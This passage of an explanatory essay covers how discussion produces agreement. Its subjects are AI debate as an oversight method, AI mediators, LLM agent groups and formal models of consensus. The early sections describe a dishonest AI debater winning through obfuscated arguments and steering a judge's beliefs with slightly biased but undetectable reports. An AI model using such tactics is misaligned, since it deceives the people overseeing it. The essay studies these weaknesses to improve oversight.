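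Developers would probably need AI judges to train debaters at scale, but these judges have weaknesses too. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 AI judges rejected wrong answers less often when the answers came with a plausible explanation. The rejection rate fell by 12.7 percentage points with a plain explanation and by 12.5 with one written to persuade, so even explanations not written to persuade misled the judges. The experiment did not include an opponent, who might correct some of these mistakes by attacking the explanation.

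A judge may also know about counterevidence and not act on it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) had AI judges list the evidence for and against a claim and then give a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra gave 27 one-sided verdicts, 18 of them after listing evidence for the other side. For Claude Sonnet 5, it was 23 of 33. Some of these verdicts may have been reasonable, since the evidence on one side can be much weaker. But debate depends on judges giving proper weight to good objections, and the results suggest that judges don't always do so, even when they are aware of them.

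### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano (2020) described a problem they had come across in debates between people. A dishonest debater can build a long argument in which every step looks plausible and at least one is false, and neither debater knows which. A capable and honest opponent is supposed to point to the faulty step, but here the honest debater is sure that the conclusion is wrong and can't show the judge which step is false.

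The earlier example about prime numbers shows how this breaks the method. There, the opponent could always pick a half of the range with a wrong count because it knew the right one. Suppose instead that counting primes is too hard for both agents, and that exactly one half is wrong at each division. The opponent must guess, and has to guess correctly about ten times in a row:

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

In 999 of 1,000 cases, the debate ends with a correct statement about a single number, and the agent that made the false claim wins.

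Judges could instead side with anyone who says a long argument must contain a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument, and the judge couldn't tell the two cases apart. Debate would then work only for claims with short arguments, or with long ones in which the debaters can find any flaw.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents a later set of rules that removes the need to name the faulty step. One agent divides the claim into parts, and the other gives a probability for each part. An honest agent can then win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. This mathematical result about idealized agents does not show how often real arguments meet that condition, or whether people could judge such a debate.

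Other theoretical work examines what happens when the judge makes mistakes. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, treat debate as a way of teaching, in which the debaters learn the right answers only from the judge's verdicts. They construct problems where a learner with a perfect judge makes at most d mistakes, but with k wrong verdicts makes a number of mistakes proportional to

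d × k

If d is 20, ten wrong verdicts could lead to about 200 wrong answers. In ordinary training on correct and incorrect labels, the number of extra mistakes stays much closer to the number of bad labels. These are worst cases, and typical problems may produce fewer mistakes. Still, a judge who is right 88% of the time might produce an AI that is right much less often.

### Steering a judge with the truth

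A debate can also reach the right verdict and mislead the judge about something else. Suppose a debater can defend a tram line by citing either travel time or one construction company's excellent record, and that both arguments are true and either would win. A debater that wants the company to get the contract will choose the second, and the judge will end up with a correct answer about the tram line and a better opinion of the company.

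*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) proves that this freedom exists even under strict rules. In its version of debate, one agent reports a probability in each round, an opponent can challenge any report that is too far off, and a random draw using that probability settles the round. Small errors don't affect who wins, so the agent can shift its reports slightly in one direction every time. If it reports 52% when the truth is 50%, nobody will notice in ten rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, this produces about 200 extra results in the chosen direction, four times the typical random variation.

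Their proof concerns how much information the transcript carries about a hidden matter, not whether it would lead a human judge to any particular belief. They propose having the opponent look for a consistent lean across many rounds, which limits this strategy but takes more work to check. Still, the result gives some formal support to the earlier worry that an AI adviser could steer people's reflection without lying.

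### An AI that drafts common ground

AI can also help people deliberate without arguing for an answer. The best-known example is the "Habermas Machine", which Google DeepMind researchers named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler and colleagues described it in *Science* in 2024. It works as follows:

1. Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
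2. A language model drafts several statements that the group might endorse, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them.
3. The members see the most promising statements, rate them and write criticisms of the winner.
4. The model revises the statement in light of the criticisms, and the members choose between the new versions.

In experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Many also shifted their own opinions towards a shared position. An analysis of the texts found that successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position. The researchers replicated the main findings in an online citizens' assembly representative of the British population.

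The experiments are good evidence that an AI mediator can increase agreement, and they suggest that it can do so without leaving out the minority. But the system searches for wording that members will endorse, so their endorsement does not show that the statement is right. People on opposite sides can both accept a sentence that is vague about what divides them. A statement that respects the majority's position also depends on who the majority is, so a group with a different balance of opinion could endorse a different conclusion just as strongly.

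### Seven minutes with an AI before the discussion

A more recent system helps people examine their own views before discussing them with others. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned Americans to one of three activities. Some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasons, their assumptions and how an opponent might think, without taking a side. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Everyone then discussed one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition, in 391 groups of three.

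| | Chatbot | Writing alone | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Narrowing of the gap between a group's most extreme members during discussion | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Average change in a person's rating from start to finish | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The gap narrowed most in the groups that had used the chatbot, which fits the idea that reflection prepares people to agree. But the differences are small, less than 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The narrowing was statistically significant within each condition, but this does not show that the conditions differed from one another. Everyone took part in a discussion, so it is unclear how much the gap would have narrowed if people had answered the survey again without a discussion.

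Judging by the last row, the chatbot seems to have mostly affected when people changed their minds. People who used it moved more before the discussion and less during it than people who watched the video, and the total change was about the same in all three conditions. The direction of change was also similar. Average opinion moved about a third of a point against facial recognition and against work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance program, and hardly moved on public broadcasting. This is modest evidence that different procedures produce similar results, at least when people begin with the same briefing.

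The chatbot seemed to improve the discussions. About 62% of the groups that had used it scored above the typical video group on an index that rewards giving reasons and respecting counterarguments. The benefit appeared in groups whose members disagreed at the start. The same language model was both the chatbot and the main scorer of the discussions, which is a reason for caution, though the researchers also compared its scores with another model's and had people check 108 messages.

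### Groups made of AI agents

If AI agents deliberated as people do, researchers could run thousands of year-long discussions and see where they ended. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, tested whether they do, using records of 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle. Each card in the puzzle has a letter on one side and a number on the other. For example, four cards might show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule might be that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. People must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule. The answer is A and 7, but many people choose A and 4.

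Shao created one AI agent for each human participant and gave it the answer that person had chosen before the discussion. The agents then discussed the puzzle. They all ran on the same DeepSeek model, in either an ordinary chat mode or a mode that reasons at length before answering.

| | Human groups | AI, chat mode | AI, reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agreement, in the 45 groups where every person spoke | 51.1% | 85.2% | 95.6% |
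| Agreed on the right answer, all 100 groups | 11% | 54% | 84% |
| Agreed on a wrong answer, all 100 groups | 13% | 32% | 12% |
| Reworded puzzle: agreed on the right answer | | 36.7% | 24.7% |
| Reworded puzzle: agreed on a wrong answer | | 43.3% | 74.0% |

The first row is the fairest comparison. About a fifth of the people never said anything, and the scoring kept their last recorded answers, which made full agreement in their groups less likely. Shao decided to focus on the 45 groups after seeing the results, but a comparison of 98 groups using the answers people submitted gave almost the same gaps (34 and 44 percentage points).

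For the reworded version, Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern" and kept the logic the same. The reasoning agents agreed even more often than before, but now they were usually wrong. They may therefore have solved the original puzzle partly because it is famous and they already knew it. The new rule was also less natural, which could have made the puzzle harder. In either case, someone who saw only the rate of agreement could not have told that the answers had become much worse.

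Shao also ran the original puzzle with the agents unable to see one another's messages. The chat agents then agreed in only 31% of groups, so most of their agreement came from exchanging messages. The reasoning agents still agreed in 91%, hardly needing discussion because each copy reached the same answer by itself. In the main experiment, only 17% of the reasoning agents kept their assigned starting answer, so the human differences of opinion meant to make each group realistic had largely disappeared by the end.

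Shared reasoning makes agreement much less informative. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of five people has a 60% chance of getting it right. If they answer independently and all give the same answer, the odds that it is right are

(0.6 ÷ 0.4)⁵ ≈ 7.6 to 1

which is a probability of 88%. Five copies of a model that always answer alike add nothing to the first copy, so the probability stays at 60%. Real copies fall somewhere between these cases. Using different models helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the errors of two models from different companies had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model and a committee of people.

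This is a problem for the plan to test idealized reflection by simulating it from many starting points. If all the simulations reached the same conclusion, the cause could be careful reflection or a bias towards that conclusion in the model running them. Researchers would have to rule out model bias before treating the result as evidence about people, for instance by checking that the simulations disagree where real people do.

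The error also isn't always in the same direction. Shao tried the same method on a classroom discussion in Japan about the ethics of using AI in hiring, a question with no correct answer. The agents held on to their opinions more than the students did and converged less. With only five groups and 20 students, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that one could not estimate agreement in human groups by subtracting a fixed amount from agreement in AI groups.

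Small choices by the experimenter can also affect the results. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) added single sentences to AI agents' descriptions and measured how the group's behavior changed. Some effects were consistent across four language models. But in a game where agents contribute to a common fund, different wordings of the same dislike of unequal outcomes moved contributions in opposite directions, and moving a sentence within the description could change its effect. The researchers recommend using such simulations to choose and refine explanations that others can then test on people.

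## Why some discussions end in agreement and others do not

Discussion brought Democrats and Republicans in Dallas closer together, pushed people in Boulder and Colorado Springs further apart, and barely changed the views of people who spent months arguing about extinction risk. Mathematical models of conversation help to explain these differences. In some, ideal reasoners exchange evidence, while in others people drift towards the opinions around them.

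### Ideal reasoners cannot agree to disagree

The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that two ideal reasoners must give the same estimate of how likely something is if they share a *prior* and their current estimates are *common knowledge*. A prior is the set of probabilities they would assign before seeing any evidence. Their estimates are common knowledge if both know the two estimates, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. They must agree even if they have seen entirely different evidence and never describe it to each other, because an estimate is itself evidence. If Alice and Bob share a prior and Bob reasons perfectly, a lower estimate from Bob suggests to Alice that he has seen something she hasn't.

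Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) how two such people reach agreement. They take turns stating their estimates, and each revises after hearing the other. They always end up agreeing if there are only finitely many things they could have observed.

Suppose Alice and Bob are mechanics who both know the repair records of 66 machines. The numbers are invented using a method from Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's *Rational Dialogues* (2023). The table shows how many machines needed a new motor.

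| | Cold | Warm | Hot | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud | 0 of 6 | 9 of 12 | No machines | 9 of 18 |
| Quiet | No machines | 0 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 48 |
| All | 0 of 6 | 9 of 36 | 24 of 24 | 33 of 66 |

Another machine of the same type comes in. Alice hears that it is loud, Bob feels that it is warm, and they tell each other only their estimates:

1. Alice says 50%. She would have said the same about a quiet machine, so Bob learns nothing.
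2. Bob says 25%. Alice works out that the machine is warm, since he would have said 0% for a cold one and 100% for a hot one.
3. Alice now knows that it is loud and warm, and says 75%.
4. Bob works out that it is loud, because Alice would have said 0% for a quiet, warm machine. He also says 75%.

They agree on a figure higher than either first estimate, whereas splitting the difference would have given 37.5%.

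People can agree without pooling what they know. Suppose Alice sees one tossed coin, Bob sees another, and they want to know whether the coins match. Each puts the chance at 50% whatever they see, so they agree at once and learn nothing, though describing the coins would settle the question. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare in their model. Still, a panel that exchanges only numbers, as many Delphi panels do, can in the same way miss something that a sentence of explanation would reveal.

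### How much talk agreement takes

Perhaps real people disagree because the conversation would take too long. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, expected to find this and proved the opposite. If two ideal reasoners share a prior, they will come within ε of each other, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, after at most

1 ÷ (δ × ε²)

messages. To come within 25 percentage points of each other with a probability of 75%, they need no more than 64 messages, however much each of them knows.

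The proof tracks the average square of their estimates across all the situations they might be in. Learning spreads estimates out towards 0 and 1, which raises this average. (Estimates of 0.5 and 0.5 have an average square of 0.25, while 0 and 1 have 0.5.) As long as the two people's estimates differ by more than ε with a probability of at least δ, each message raises the average by at least δε². The average cannot exceed 1, so this can continue for at most 1/(δε²) messages.

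Aaronson gives a method for reasoners with limited computing power to calculate their messages, but concedes that it takes far too many steps to be practical.

Real arguments are very different from arguments between ideal reasoners. If Bob says 5% and Alice says 90%, an ideal Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, because her estimate already allows for what he might know. By that standard, the sceptics in the 2023 study of AI risk should have expected to end up close to the other side's estimate soon after hearing it, but they hardly moved in eight weeks.

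This doesn't prove that the two sides were irrational. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that any finite series of estimates could be the start of a rational exchange, provided nobody disagrees with a person who has just claimed certainty. Two rational people can repeat the same opposing estimates a hundred times and then agree. But Aaronson's bound makes a long stalemate unlikely if people share a prior, so it is more plausible that the two sides had different priors, reasoned imperfectly or did not trust each other's reasoning.

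The theorems also don't guarantee that people who agree are right. Aaronson points out that two people who ignored all their evidence and said 50% would agree without any discussion. Two careful people may also agree on a mistake if their shared prior is badly wrong.

### When people read the same evidence differently

A standard result in statistics is that two people with different priors will come to agree if they see the same endless series of observations, neither has ruled out the truth, and both know how the observations relate to it. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) examined what happens when people are slightly unsure about that relationship.

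Suppose two doctors each give a drug a 50% chance of working. Both expect about 80% of trials to favor the drug if it works and 20% if it doesn't. After thousands of trials, the share settles at 60%, which both had thought very unlikely. The first doctor had given a result like this a probability of 0.9% if the drug works, because trials are often badly run, and 0.1% if it doesn't. The second had reversed those figures, because companies hide bad results. For each of them,

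new odds = old odds × (chance of a 60% share if the drug works ÷ chance if it doesn't)

The first doctor's odds become 9 to 1 in favor of the drug, and the second's become 9 to 1 against. Another thousand trials with the same share would not bring them closer, since they already agree on the share and disagree about what it implies about the drug.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove a stronger result than this example. For any case in which the standard result predicts agreement, there is a form of doubt, as small as one likes, that leaves both people almost certain they will end up disagreeing significantly. Each can be nearly sure of learning the truth while the other doesn't.

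However, the outcome depends on the form of the doubt. In one family of cases, agreement survives if the probability of surprising results falls off very quickly, as in a bell curve, but can fail if it falls off more slowly. The theorem therefore shows that unlimited evidence can fail to produce agreement, but not how often this happens.

People sometimes reinterpret evidence in this way. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons program. Radioactive residue at three sites would be strong evidence of a program, but residue everywhere in the country would make the inspectors suspect their instruments. Some disputes in earlier sections look similar. Participants in the AI risk study drew opposite conclusions from the prospect of explosive economic growth, and supporters of rival theories of consciousness found reasons to discount failed predictions.

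Acemoglu and colleagues also found that two people's beliefs can become very close, stay close for a long time and then move apart. At first, both people draw the same rough conclusions from the evidence. Finer details matter only much later, and the two people interpret them differently. So people whose views converge during a discussion may not stay in agreement.

All these theorems concern probabilities. Two members of a hospital committee can share a prior and all their evidence, agree on every fact about two patients, and still choose different patients because they weigh age and waiting time differently. The theorems would apply to that choice only if it had a correct answer that both members were trying to estimate.

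### Agreement by averaging

Other models leave out evidence. In a 1974 model by the statistician Morris DeGroot, each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and other people's. Suppose two people start at 0 and 1, and each gives their own view a weight of 0.7 and the other's 0.3. After one round they are at 0.3 and 0.7, so the gap has fallen from 1 to 0.4. Each further round multiplies the gap by 0.4 again, so their opinions converge on 0.5.

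Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, studied a more general model in which whatever shaped people's first opinions continues to affect them. Suppose that in every round each person's starting view gets half the weight, and the average from DeGroot's model gets the other half. The gap then follows

new gap = (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.4 × old gap)

and settles where the new gap equals the old one, at 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625.

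| Round | Gap in DeGroot's model | Gap in Friedkin and Johnsen's model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.064 | 0.628 |
| Eventually | 0 | 0.625 |

People in this model listen to one another in every round, but even if their starting views get only a tenth of the weight, a gap of about 0.16 between their views remains forever.

The two people in DeGroot's example end in agreement whether the truth is 0.5, 0.9 or anything else, because the model does not include the truth. The value they agree on depends on how much weight each gives the other's view. If the person at 0 gave the other's view a weight of only 0.1, and the person at 1 still gave 0.3, they would agree on 0.25. The more stubborn person would have more influence without having better reasons.

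Averaging also cannot take a group outside the range of opinions it began with, so it cannot explain how the two mechanics went from 50% and 25% to 75%. In Dallas, Democrats and Republicans both became more welcoming to refugees, so the two parties did not simply move towards each other. But averaging could still produce a shift like that if participants trusted some individuals more than others. In a master's thesis, *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, Sahrani (2025) fitted a version of DeGroot's model to the Dallas data and reproduced some of the changes in opinion. Trust based on ego fitted the data better than trust based on knowledge, which suggests that the best-informed participants were not necessarily the most persuasive. A good fit doesn't show that people were averaging, though, since an exchange of arguments might produce similar changes.

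### What groups fail to mention

The mechanics agreed on the right estimate because what each said revealed what the other needed to know. Groups often do worse, even when everyone is honest. In an experiment reported in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), groups of four students chose among three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, and the other two each had four good and four bad. When every student read all the information, 83% of the groups chose A.

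Other groups collectively had the same information, but each student read all four of A's bad points and only two of its good points, a different two for each person. Psychologists call this arrangement a *hidden profile*, because nobody can see which option is best until the members combine what they know. Only 18% of these groups chose A, although the researchers had warned students that others might have information they lacked.

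Simple probability explains part of the failure. If each student has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. People also tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer. In one version of the experiment, support for candidate B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it. Afterwards, students remembered more of the winner's good points, which most of them had known from the start.

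A 2012 meta-analysis, summarized in *Consilience* (2026), confirmed that groups spend much more time on shared than unshared information and are less likely to find the right answer when the profile is hidden. Discussion can still help. In experiments reported in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025), people's accuracy rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% afterwards, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the information. Groups of AI agents failed in a similar way. Longer discussions did not solve the problem, but a structured way of sharing information helped a great deal.

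People can also stay silent because they think their side is winning. Chingoma and Haret's *Deliberation as Evidence Disclosure* gives an example with three people and two plans. Of five equally weighty facts, three favor plan A and two favor plan B. The first person knows one fact for A, the second knows the other two, and the third knows both facts for B. Plan A leads by two votes to one, so its supporters see no need to speak. The third person reveals the facts for B. The first now knows one fact for A and two for B, and switches to B. The second knows two for each and says nothing. The discussion ends with the worse plan ahead, although nobody lied or gave in to pressure.

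If the second person had spoken up while undecided, A would have won. When people are this reluctant to speak, Chingoma and Haret can guarantee a win for the best option only if it has at least *n* times as much evidence as the runner-up, where *n* is the number of people.

The order of speaking matters too. Using a similar model, *Deliberation and epistemic democracy* (Ding and Pivato, 2021) found that if dissenters reveal one fact at a time and everyone updates after each one, the majority reaches the decision it would have made with all the facts, under fairly broad conditions. If all the dissenters speak before anyone updates, the group can get stuck on the wrong answer.

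### Which disagreements would more time settle?

Most real discussions involve several of these processes, so sorting the earlier cases by cause takes some judgment. The table gives a fairly clear case for each cause.

| Main cause | Case | Likely effect of more time |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled information | Two opposed camps of students moved towards each other after exchanging arguments | Helps until people have shared what they know |
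| Social pressure | Planners on a Delphi panel moved towards a false average | More agreement, but no more accuracy |
| A rule that forces agreement | Some jurors joined unanimous verdicts that they privately rejected | More verdicts, and only sometimes more persuasion |
| New evidence | Magnetic stripes on the sea floor ended the dispute over continental drift | Helps if people use it to gather evidence |
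| Different starting assumptions or values | Sceptics and concerned participants understood each other's case about AI risk and still disagreed | Little, unless people revise the assumptions themselves |

Like-minded groups belong in two rows, because their members both pool one-sided arguments and compare themselves with one another. More time might not correct the one-sidedness, since hidden-profile experiments suggest that groups tend to repeat what everyone already knows. Inviting an opponent, or asking each member in turn for a fact nobody has mentioned, would probably correct it better than another hour of the same discussion.

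Deliberative polls are harder to classify. Their design suggests that opinions change because participants share information, but most of the changes in Dallas faded after people returned home, and social pressure there may have contributed. A longer event would not change what people hear afterwards.

On juries, longer deliberation might let some dissenters persuade the majority, but it might also wear down the people who are holding out.

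The disputes over continental drift and climate sensitivity suggest that a long delay on a question of fact is most useful when people spend the time gathering evidence and agree on how to interpret it.

Different starting assumptions are the hardest cause to judge, because the ideal reasoners in Aumann's theorem have already worked out every consequence of their beliefs, and real people have not. Someone who thinks for a year may find that two of their principles conflict, or that an unquestioned assumption has an implication they can't accept. They might then change the assumption without seeing any new evidence. None of these models includes that kind of change, so we cannot use them to tell whether it would bring people together. The philosophers who answered the same survey eleven years apart had plenty of time to rethink their assumptions, but their overall division on most questions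 hardly changed.
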